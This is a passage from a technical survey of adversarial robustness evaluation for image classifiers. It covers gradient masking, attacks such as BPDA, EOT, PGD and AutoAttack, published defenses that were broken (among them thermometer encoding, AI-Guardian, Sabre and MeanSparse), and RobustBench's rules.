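For a pixel value of 0.66, the ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these up recovers the original bits. The first six ramps have a slope of 1, so the attacker adds up the loss gradients for those six entries to decide which way to move the pixel. This is a crude guide because it leaves out the seventh bit, which would switch on if the value rose past 0.7 but whose ramp has a slope of zero at 0.66. The attack still broke the defense on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, which is about 8/255.

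| Attack | Accuracy with encoding alone | Accuracy with encoding and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' own attack | 50% | 80% |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained model | – | 67% |
| BPDA | 0% | 30% |

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which has no encoding, kept 47% accuracy in the same study. Adding the encoding made the model less robust because the version with the encoding had trained against a weak attack.

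### Averaging over randomness, and avoiding a long computation

Consider a defense that applies a randomly chosen transformation t to each input. The attacker knows how the defense draws t but not which t it will draw, and so wants a change that raises the loss on average. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

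Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others introduced in 2017, handles a randomized defense by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and each draw adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the wrong sign 46% of the time. Averaging 100 draws cuts the noise to 0.1 and the share of wrong signs to 16%, and averaging 400 cuts that share to about 2%. Averaging k draws requires k gradient computations per attack step. If the random transformation also has no useful derivative, the attacker can apply backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to each draw and average the results.

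For vanishing or exploding gradients, Athalye and colleagues used reparameterization. Suppose g is a long optimization loop that replaces each picture with the closest one that a generative model can produce. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The generative model itself is a natural choice. Setting x = h(z) gives

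f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

With the loop gone, the attacker can search over z with ordinary gradients. This works only if g leaves those pictures unchanged. Defense-GAN, a defense of this type, projected imperfectly and changed the attacker's pictures enough to spoil the attack, so Athalye and colleagues had to fall back on BPDA, with less success.

### Nine defenses from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, leaving out two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They attacked each defense within the threat model its designers had specified, using 100 to 10,000 gradient steps.

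| Defense | Data | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbors | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2, normalized) | 0% |
| Random removal of neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend (generative purifier) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
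| Defense-GAN (generative purifier) | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2, normalized) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues counted six of those as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. Including the detector is slightly unfair, since its designers said they had not meant it as a defense.

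The other two defenses both used adversarial training, and their claims held up. Mądry and colleagues had reported slightly lower accuracy for their model than the 47% found in this study. The cascade defense, which also trains on adversarial examples from an earlier model, kept 15% accuracy. Its designers had claimed only 16% because they had tested it with a strong attack.

### Signs of masking

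A tester can often notice masking before knowing its cause, because it makes attacks perform in an order that shouldn't be possible. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- **A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack.** PGD can reach any picture that FGSM can, so if FGSM succeeds more often, PGD has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too. Thermometer encoding showed this sign in its designers' own results, where transferred examples left 67% accuracy and the white-box attack left 80%.
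- **An attack with no limit on the change fails to reach 100% success.** With no limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
- **A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** Every change that a small budget allows is also within the larger one.
- **Random search finds errors that gradients miss.** Random changes are a very inefficient way to fool a model. If 100,000 random tries turn up an error where PGD found none, the gradients are not doing their job.

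Some of these signs appear even in models that nobody tried to defend. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes tests on classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Many were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, as in distillation. One network, trained only on clearly filled and empty bubbles, kept 100% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack that could change every pixel by the full 255 steps. An attack that used the difference between the logits reduced its accuracy to 0%. For a copy also trained on ambiguous marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, although a larger budget should never help the defender. The logit attack reduced accuracy to 0% at both budgets.

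A model that masks its gradients can still have some robustness. The network trained on clear bubbles also kept 100% accuracy under the logit attack at 8/255. The cross-entropy result at that budget was correct, but a tester who had run only that attack would have had no reason to trust it.

Passing all five tests does not rule out masking either. Each test compares upper bounds on robust accuracy, which can be in the expected order even when all of them are far too high. A transfer attack may fail because the substitute model is a poor match, and random search may fail because it is weak. Masking may also affect only the region near the original images, so an attack with an unlimited budget can escape it and reach 100% success. In the ballot study, another network's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack never rose as the budget grew, so it passed that test. But at a budget of 64/255, its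 accuracy was 100% under this attack and 58.4% under the logit attack.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that most of these tests give a yes-or-no answer, and proposes graded measures instead. Graded measures can also miss masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient at the point where an attack stops to estimate how much more the loss could rise. A high value means that the attack has not converged. But on a distilled network whose gradients round to zero, the estimate would also be zero, which is the best possible score.

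Signs of gradient masking show that an attack is failing, but they don't identify the cause. Poorly chosen attack settings can produce the same signs. Carlini broke the Sabre defense in 2024 and traced the signs in its results to a bug in its evaluation code.

### When adversarial training masks gradients

Adversarial training held up well in the ICLR study, but it can also mask gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes an early case. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM examples computed on the network itself fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those computed on a substitute model fooled it 38.54% of the time.

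Training on one-step attacks can also fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255. Within one pass through the training data, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted FGSM. Pan repeated the run, saving the network every 100 batches, and found that most of the collapse happened between two saved copies, with PGD accuracy dropping from 44% to 11% and accuracy on clean images rising from 73% to 80%. After the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step attack was 86%, so a developer who relied on that attack would have thought the model was improving.

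Pan's explanation involves the same arithmetic as distillation. A network can increase its logit margins without changing any label, and as the margins grow, the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially and short attacks stall. The training loss hardly changes, so training does not reverse this growth. *SORA* (2026) lists several remedies others have tried, including random starting points for the attack and training that keeps gradients aligned across the permitted region. Pan instead monitors accuracy under 10-step PGD and, if it drops, resets the network's weights to their running average. This worked in every run of a modified training method, but not with plain FGSM training.

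Multi-step training is less prone to gradient masking, but it can still produce it. Li and colleagues studied TRADES, a popular variant that trains a network to give similar outputs for an original image and its attacked version. Training can achieve this by making the network robust, or by making its loss surface so jagged that the attack used in training can't find changes that alter the output much. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and changed only the random seed between runs.

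| Run | 10-step PGD | Square Attack (black-box) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A developer choosing between the two runs by PGD accuracy would have picked the one that was about half as robust. With these settings, accuracy under PGD and Square Attack differed by at least 8 percentage points in 7 of 10 runs. Doubling either the batch size or the weight on the term that keeps the outputs similar reduced that to 0 of 10.

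## Setting the attack's parameters and checking that it worked

An attack can also fail on a model with good gradients if the tester chooses poor settings. PGD needs a loss to maximize, a step size, a number of steps, a starting point and a number of restarts. Carlini and colleagues warn that these choices can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. A real attacker would tune them, so the tester has to as well.

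### Choosing the loss

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) compares three of the losses that can stand in for the attacker's goal of a wrong label. Here z is the list of logits and y is the correct class.

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −z_y + log Σᵢ e^(zᵢ) |
| Margin | −z_y + (largest other logit) |
| Targeted at class t | −z_y + z_t |

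Attacks that use cross-entropy can stall on very confident models, as they did with defensive distillation. The margin loss from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* avoids this problem and is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. However, it always targets the wrong class that currently has the highest score, and the perturbation budget may be too small to make the model predict that class.

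Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional input and three classes. Moving the input right raises the score of one wrong class, but never above that of the correct class, while moving it left makes the other wrong class score highest. PGD with the margin loss moves right from half of all random starting points, so two starts find the error only 75% of the time. An attack that targets the class on the left finds it from any start. Their MultiTargeted attack therefore runs PGD separately against each wrong class and keeps any misclassified input it finds.

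Gowal and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, MultiTargeted always finds an error if one exists. On random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts found 96.16% of the possible errors, and 92.39% when only one wrong class could win. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and they constructed cases where ordinary PGD does better than MultiTargeted.

On a model with useful gradients, the choice of loss usually makes little difference. MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, compared with the 45.8% they measured with 20-step PGD. On their MNIST model, carefully tuned ordinary PGD lowered accuracy to 88.21%, and MultiTargeted lowered it to 88.36%. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average, though cross-entropy beat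 it on some models. Using both losses in the same run lowered robust accuracy by about one more percentage point.

The choice of loss can greatly change the measured accuracy of a model that hinders the attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran an automated version of PGD with two losses. On a distilled network, accuracy under attack was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with a loss based on differences between logits. On a defense that rejects suspicious inputs, it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with the logit-based loss. Testing both defenses with only one of these losses would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of them.

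### Step size and number of steps

Suppose the budget is 8/255 and a tester runs five steps of 1/255, starting from the original image. No pixel value can move by more than 5/255, so the attack never reaches the edge of the permitted region. The tester reports robustness at 8/255 but has tested at most 5/255. If the model is nearly linear, the attack achieves at most five-eighths of the possible shift in the score.

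A random start only partly solves this. Suppose the worst change to a pixel is +8/255, and its starting offset is equally likely to be anywhere from −8/255 to +8/255. Five upward steps of 1/255 reach +8/255 only if the offset starts at +3/255 or higher, which happens 31% of the time. A pixel that starts at −8/255 ends at −3/255, still below its original value. Crossing the whole range of 16/255 takes eight steps of 2/255, and more if the gradient changes sign on the way.

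Steps can also be too large. A step of 16/255 moves every pixel to the edge of its allowed range wherever it starts, so the attack can't try any values in between.

Running an attack for too few steps can make a broken defense look as good as a working one. One defense used several networks trained to disagree with each other, and its designers tested it with ten steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues repeated that test on 100 images and measured 48% accuracy, which fell to 0% with 100 steps. An adversarially trained model in the same study had 48% accuracy with 100 steps.

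Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although the attack on one defense took a million. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Many papers use cross-entropy loss, signed gradients and a constant step of about a tenth of the budget. Gowal and colleagues found that these settings were not the best for any model they tested over a year. They usually start with the margin loss and Adam, an optimizer that adapts each value's step to its recent gradients. They set the step size to 0.1, then divide it by ten halfway through the run and again at three-quarters. They still tune these settings for each model. Some newer attacks adjust the step size automatically.

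### Restarts, and which result to keep

PGD climbs toward a nearby peak in the loss, which may not be the highest one. If each random start succeeds with probability p, at least one of r independent starts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. Gowal and colleagues calculated that two starts would find the error only 25% of the time in a harder version of their one-dimensional example. This implies p is about 13%, so the attacker would need about 32 starts to find the error 99% of the time.

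Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more random starts have worked well in practice. Gowal and colleagues suggest that, when computing time is limited, evaluators tune the other settings with one start and then use the remaining time for restarts. Restarts help little when the gradient is zero everywhere, because each one only adds random noise.

An attack can also find a picture that fools the model but return a later one that doesn't. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular software libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the picture from the last step, even if only an earlier picture had fooled the model. When they repeated the original test of a defense with a very jagged loss surface, this happened on 23% of the images. Checking the model's answer after every step and keeping the best picture fixes the problem.

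### Checking the results

To see whether an attack has converged, a tester can double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the original number was too low. An unchanged success rate is weaker evidence of convergence, since extra steps also make no difference when the attack's gradient is zero from the start.

Another check is to raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At some budgets, there is a limit on accuracy that no defense can exceed. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of middle gray. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can therefore replace every test image with the same solid gray square. The model can't tell which digit the square used to be, so with ten equally common classes, its accuracy is at most 10%. (MNIST's classes are slightly uneven, so always answering "1" would score about 11%.) The attacker doesn't need gradients or access to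 the model, so no defense can get around this limit. At a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other.

Other distances have similar limits. Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a paper cannot credibly claim that its defense forces attackers to make a larger median change.

Accuracy under attack should also never exceed accuracy without an attack, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. When it does, the attack may be altering images that the model already misclassifies and accidentally causing the model to get some of them right. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a published test with this bug. The attack moved images away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct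 label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. Evaluators can prevent this by counting every image that the model misclassifies without an attack as a failure.

Attacks that don't use gradients provide an independent check on gradient-based attacks. A tester can estimate the slope for one pixel value by raising and lowering it slightly and comparing the two losses. Repeating this for every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries per gradient, so SPSA and NES sample random directions instead. The Boundary Attack needs only the model's predicted label and follows the boundary between the correct label and the wrong ones. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one attack that reads the model's confidence and one that sees only labels. These attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image, so a quick run that fails is very little evidence that the defense works.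 They also tend to work poorly on randomized models. Testers should compare the results with those of gradient-based attacks image by image.

### Impossible figures at a leading conference

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading security conference, accepted defenses in 2023 and 2024 whose published results failed these checks. The 2023 defense, AI-Guardian, covers part of each image with a secret pattern. It trains a network to give shuffled labels when the pattern is present, then unshuffles them. Its designers reported that attackers with a budget of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time. Carlini points out that pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, and a larger budget adds nothing.

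Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, lists other warning signs. On MNIST, one attack's success rate fell from 20% to under 10% when the budget rose from 0.75 to 1. The designers also reported that attackers who could overwrite the central 90% of an image succeeded less than 15% of the time. Carlini concedes that this is not strictly impossible, but the model would have to recognize digits from the border of the image alone.

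The designers had not tested whether an attacker could extract the secret. Carlini found the position of the pattern by changing one pixel at a time, since pixels hidden beneath it have no effect on the output. This took 785 queries for a 28-by-28 image. After also recovering the pattern and the shuffled labels, he got 92% of images classified with a wrong label he had chosen, at a budget of 0.25. Accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the 98% the designers had claimed.

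### Sabre: four versions and four breaks

Sabre, a 2024 defense, filters each input before it reaches an adversarially trained network. Its designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. They also reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same gray square and so limits any model to about 10%. On a set of spoken commands, they reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Accuracy also appeared to rise with stronger attacks, from 91.2% under FGSM to 95.7% under 20-step PGD.

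In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced these results to a single line in the evaluation code. The filter already had a usable gradient, but the code wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a much cruder one. Deleting the wrapper reduced accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 to below 5%, and raising the number of attack steps from 7 to 100 reduced it to 0%. The same correction reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 0%. The designers accepted this result and then released three more versions of the code.

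| Version | What hindered the attack | Carlini's change to the attack | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An unnecessary BPDA wrapper | Removed the wrapper | 0% accuracy |
| First repair | A rounding step with a backward slope | Added a BPDA wrapper | 0% accuracy |
| Second repair | A rounding step with zero slope | Left out the rounding while computing the attack | 0% accuracy |
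| Third repair | Gradients that pointed the wrong way, for unknown reasons | Reversed every step | 4% accuracy |

The first repair rounded pixel values with a function meant to have a useful slope. But the code also subtracted a small multiple of the input, so the output sloped slightly downward between jumps. PGD followed that slope away from inputs the model misclassified. Carlini got his CIFAR-10 result on a model he trained himself with the designers' code, because they had not supplied a trained one.

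On MNIST, the first repair rounded every pixel to black or white, and Carlini's attack succeeded on only 21% of images. The rounding caused this resistance. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which rounds back to 0, so only pixels of intermediate brightness can flip. An earlier defense that used this rounding alone had let attacks succeed 13% of the time, so Sabre's other parts had weakened the defense. When Carlini changed the rounding to the nearest tenth, the attack succeeded every time.

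The second repair, in May 2024, changed about 300 lines and appeared to give 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The only change that mattered rounded inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient zero. The third repair removed all rounding, although the designers had called it a necessary part of the defense. Their own PGD test raised this version's accuracy to 100%, so Carlini subtracted each step instead of adding it.

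The designers said that they had used BPDA only to guarantee a gradient. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to Sabre filtering more strongly when there is more noise, which also removes noise already present in the original recordings. That might explain why the model does better on the altered recordings, but an attacker would still have done better by leaving the recordings alone. The designers accepted the gray-square argument in theory but replied that no attack is guaranteed to find such a change, although the argument already specifies the change to make.

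They also said that attacks that don't use gradients fell outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute gradients can choose not to use them.

### The 2019 checklist and automatic indicators

Most of these checks appear in the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, which also covers the test setup. If a defense uses randomness, the tester should fix the random choices and confirm that the attack then works. If a defense adds several parts to a model, the tester should remove the protective ones and attack what remains. A new attack should first break a model with known weaknesses. Comparisons with older defenses should use the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for them. Sabre's paper listed adversarial training at 30% accuracy on MNIST with a perturbation size of 0.3, when the correct figure is about 90%, which made Sabre's improvement look much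 bigger.

Carlini and colleagues advise against following the checklist mechanically. They expect that some useless defenses would pass every item, and note that Mądry and colleagues' model does not pass them all. Researchers also often ignored the checklist. Pintor and colleagues point out that the 13 defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 came out after it, and their robustness was still overstated.

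Pintor and colleagues tried to automate part of the work with six indicators that a program computes while the attack runs.

| Problem | Automatic sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | Use BPDA or a loss based on logits |
| Noisy loss | Tiny random changes alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Average over many samples |
| Discarded success | An earlier step fooled the model but the last one did not | Keep the best picture |
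| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Attack on a simplified copy | The result fools the copy but not the defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Search stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Change the loss |

"Indicators of Attack Failure" repeated the original tests of seven defenses that others had already shown to be weak or that had flawed evaluations. At least one indicator was triggered for each defense. After the attacks were fixed with the paper's remedies, the defenses' accuracy under attack fell from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. No indicator was triggered for an ordinary network or for an adversarially trained one.

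The indicators are harder to interpret on strong models. Pintor and colleagues tested six well-regarded defenses, and on each one the attack with no budget limit failed on at least two of ten images. They called all six evaluations unreliable. The attack had clearly got stuck, but its failure with no limit does not show how much a better attack would lower accuracy at 8/255. Pintor and colleagues also acknowledge that a stronger attack may succeed even when no indicator is triggered.

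### Planting an error for the attack to find

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which plants an error in the model and checks whether the attack finds it. For each test image, it works like this:

1. Draw random pictures well inside the permitted region, and one or more at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original image and the inner pictures, and another to the edge pictures. Skip the image if this layer makes any mistakes.
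4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the original image.

The edge pictures are adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none has missed one that exists. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test.

Nobody had yet broken two of those 11 defenses. The original attack on one of them scored 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues found that some layers kept updating their internal averages during the attack, which changed the model. They froze those layers and raised the PGD steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

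The other defense used a detector to reject suspicious inputs, so it requires two versions of the test. The attack has to find a planted error that the detector accepts in one version and one that the detector rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector should not pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and lowered the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

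The planted error must be neither too easy nor too hard to find. Zimmermann and colleagues start with a hard version and make it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. They then run random search with about the same number of tries as the attack. If random search does almost as well, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong. For one defense, random search succeeded over 75% of the time and they could not make the test harder, so a weak attack passed. The attack that accidentally corrected mistakes also passed, because the new model makes no mistakes on the original images. Four later attacks failed the test even though they had broken the real defenses, which suggests that still stronger attacks exist.

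### Attack paths and quick screening

Two studies from 2026 looked for more information in the attack's path or for a way to screen models with less computation. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. With an attack budget of 0.1, two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, as would be expected from their similar accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%. At a budget of 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but the experiment compares losses at one budget with accuracies at another, so it shows that behavior at one budget can be a bad guide to behavior at a larger one. Durgule also found that the number of steps before each image failed separated the models better, but the share of images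 that survive every step is already close to robust accuracy.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, proposes screening models before running compute-intensive attacks. One measure compares the distances between classes with the distances within them in a network's last hidden layer. It ranked ten CIFAR-10 models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack, using about 12 seconds of GPU time per model instead of 360. This could help a tester decide which models to examine first, but it cannot show whether an attack on any of them worked.

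Talluri also reports that the screen detected 92% of 12 known cases of gradient masking. But Talluri chose the threshold for the screen's main masking signal to reach that rate on the same 12 cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the screen would detect new ones. That signal is a large average gradient, which a distilled network would not show. Among the ten CIFAR-10 models, the signal flagged only the two least robust, and Talluri gives no separate evidence that either masks its gradients.

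## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Tuning an attack for each new defense takes time and skill, and Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could get it wrong. In 2020 they published AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning. It runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model, and the tester chooses only the images, the distance and the budget. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defense and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

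Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They differ in the loss they use.

### Auto-PGD

Large steps let PGD explore the permitted region, and small steps let it climb to the top of a nearby peak in the loss. With a fixed step size, the tester has to guess a compromise. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of each value's permitted range, and halves it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

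- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The highest loss found so far has not risen since the last check, and the attack did not halve the step size at that check.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best image it has found and continues from there. For example, with a budget of 8/255, the first step size is 16/255. If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raised the loss, the step size drops to 8/255.

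A step of 16/255 would normally push every pixel to the edge of its range. APGD softens this with momentum. It moves each pixel 75% of the way to where the gradient step leads and adds 25% of the pixel's previous move. A pixel that is still at its original value and did not move last time therefore shifts by 6/255 instead of 8/255.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. The best single version of PGD left 54.84% accuracy on average, and APGD left 54.00%. The gain is small, but the tester no longer has to find the right step size. APGD mostly lost on models with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

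### The difference-of-logits ratio

Cross-entropy fails on models with very large logits, as defensive distillation showed. Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. The loss is positive only when the model is wrong.

Suppose an image has logits of 12, 4 and 2, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(12 − 4)/(12 − 2) = −0.8. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −(1,200 − 400)/(1,200 − 200), which is also −0.8. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the number cancels in both differences. Since rescaling the logits leaves the loss unchanged on every image, it also leaves the gradient unchanged, and a designer cannot hide errors by making the logits larger. With cross-entropy, the margin of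 800 would make the gradient round to zero.

The margin loss is the numerator of the DLR loss. On individual models, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

AutoAttack also uses a targeted version of DLR, which it runs against nine wrong classes in turn. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, and the nine with the highest scores on datasets with more classes. In the numerator, the target's logit replaces the largest wrong-class logit. If the denominator stayed the same, it would equal the numerator whenever the target had the third-highest logit, and the loss would be stuck at −1. Croce and Hein therefore subtract the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator, instead of the third-highest alone.

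### FAB and Square Attack

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change to the input that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves toward it. It uses gradients of the logits, so it avoids the rounding problem in the softmax.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the picture and keeps the change if the model's scores move toward a wrong label. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Square Attack is usually weaker than the other three attacks, but it can expose errors that gradient-based attacks miss.

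### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the designers had used an attack that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomized models, averaging gradients over 20 draws, and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all of them.

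The results for individual attacks show why one is not enough.

| Defense | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets (CIFAR-10) | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Adversarial interpolation (CIFAR-10) | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% | 68.7% |
| Jacobian regularization (CIFAR-10) | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
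| Mądry and colleagues (MNIST) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

The cross-entropy attack hardly affected the level-sets model, which is 81.3% accurate without an attack. Almost every entry in the loss gradient was zero, and simply dividing the model's logits by a constant made ordinary PGD work much better. FAB failed badly on the model with Jacobian regularization. On MNIST, Square Attack beat all three gradient-based attacks. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. It came within 12 points of the best attack on every model, while the cross-entropy attack fell short by as much as 89 points.

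### RobustBench's rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. The leaderboard has ℓ∞ tracks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and for ImageNet at 4/255, and an ℓ2 track for CIFAR-10 at 0.5. Separate tracks measure average accuracy on images corrupted by fog, blur and other non-adversarial damage.

To enter, designers need a public paper and must hand over the trained model, so that the organizers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organizers exclude three kinds of defense because they know of no standard attack that works reliably on them:

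- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for instance because they round their inputs. An attacker can use BPDA, but someone has to choose the substitute function for each defense.
- Randomized models, which can label the same image differently from one run to the next. Even the definition of robust accuracy is then different, and the noise weakens standard attacks.
- Models that run an optimization loop on each input, because computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

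Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses, unless they come with a proof, often obstruct gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test.

The software also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. The defense by Xiao and colleagues prompted this rule. The four attacks together had left it with 18.5% accuracy, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced that to 7.4%.

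Anyone with a stronger attack can submit a result. The leaderboard shows each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest robust accuracy from any evaluation, and ranks models by the lowest.

### Stronger attacks on the top entries

MeanSparse appeared to set a RobustBench record but no longer holds it. It takes an adversarially trained network and adds a filter that replaces internal values close to their average with the average. The filter's slope is zero for those values, so it blocks part of the gradient. The model still has enough gradient to meet the entry rules, but RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 73.10% under APGD with BPDA, compared with 75.28% under AutoAttack. The lower figure puts MeanSparse below the network it started from, which now ranks first.

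The same thing happened to two other MeanSparse models, one of them in the CIFAR-100 track of RobustBench.

| Network | Without the filter | With the filter, AutoAttack | With the filter, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

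The filter helped in each case under AutoAttack but did slight harm under the attack with BPDA. The automatic warning did not flag any of these models because it is triggered only by errors that Square Attack finds and the gradient-based attacks miss.

An earlier entry followed the same pattern. Its designers added a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network with 66.56% robust accuracy. The combined model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but also testing it on adversarial examples computed on the original network lowered that to 64.20%.

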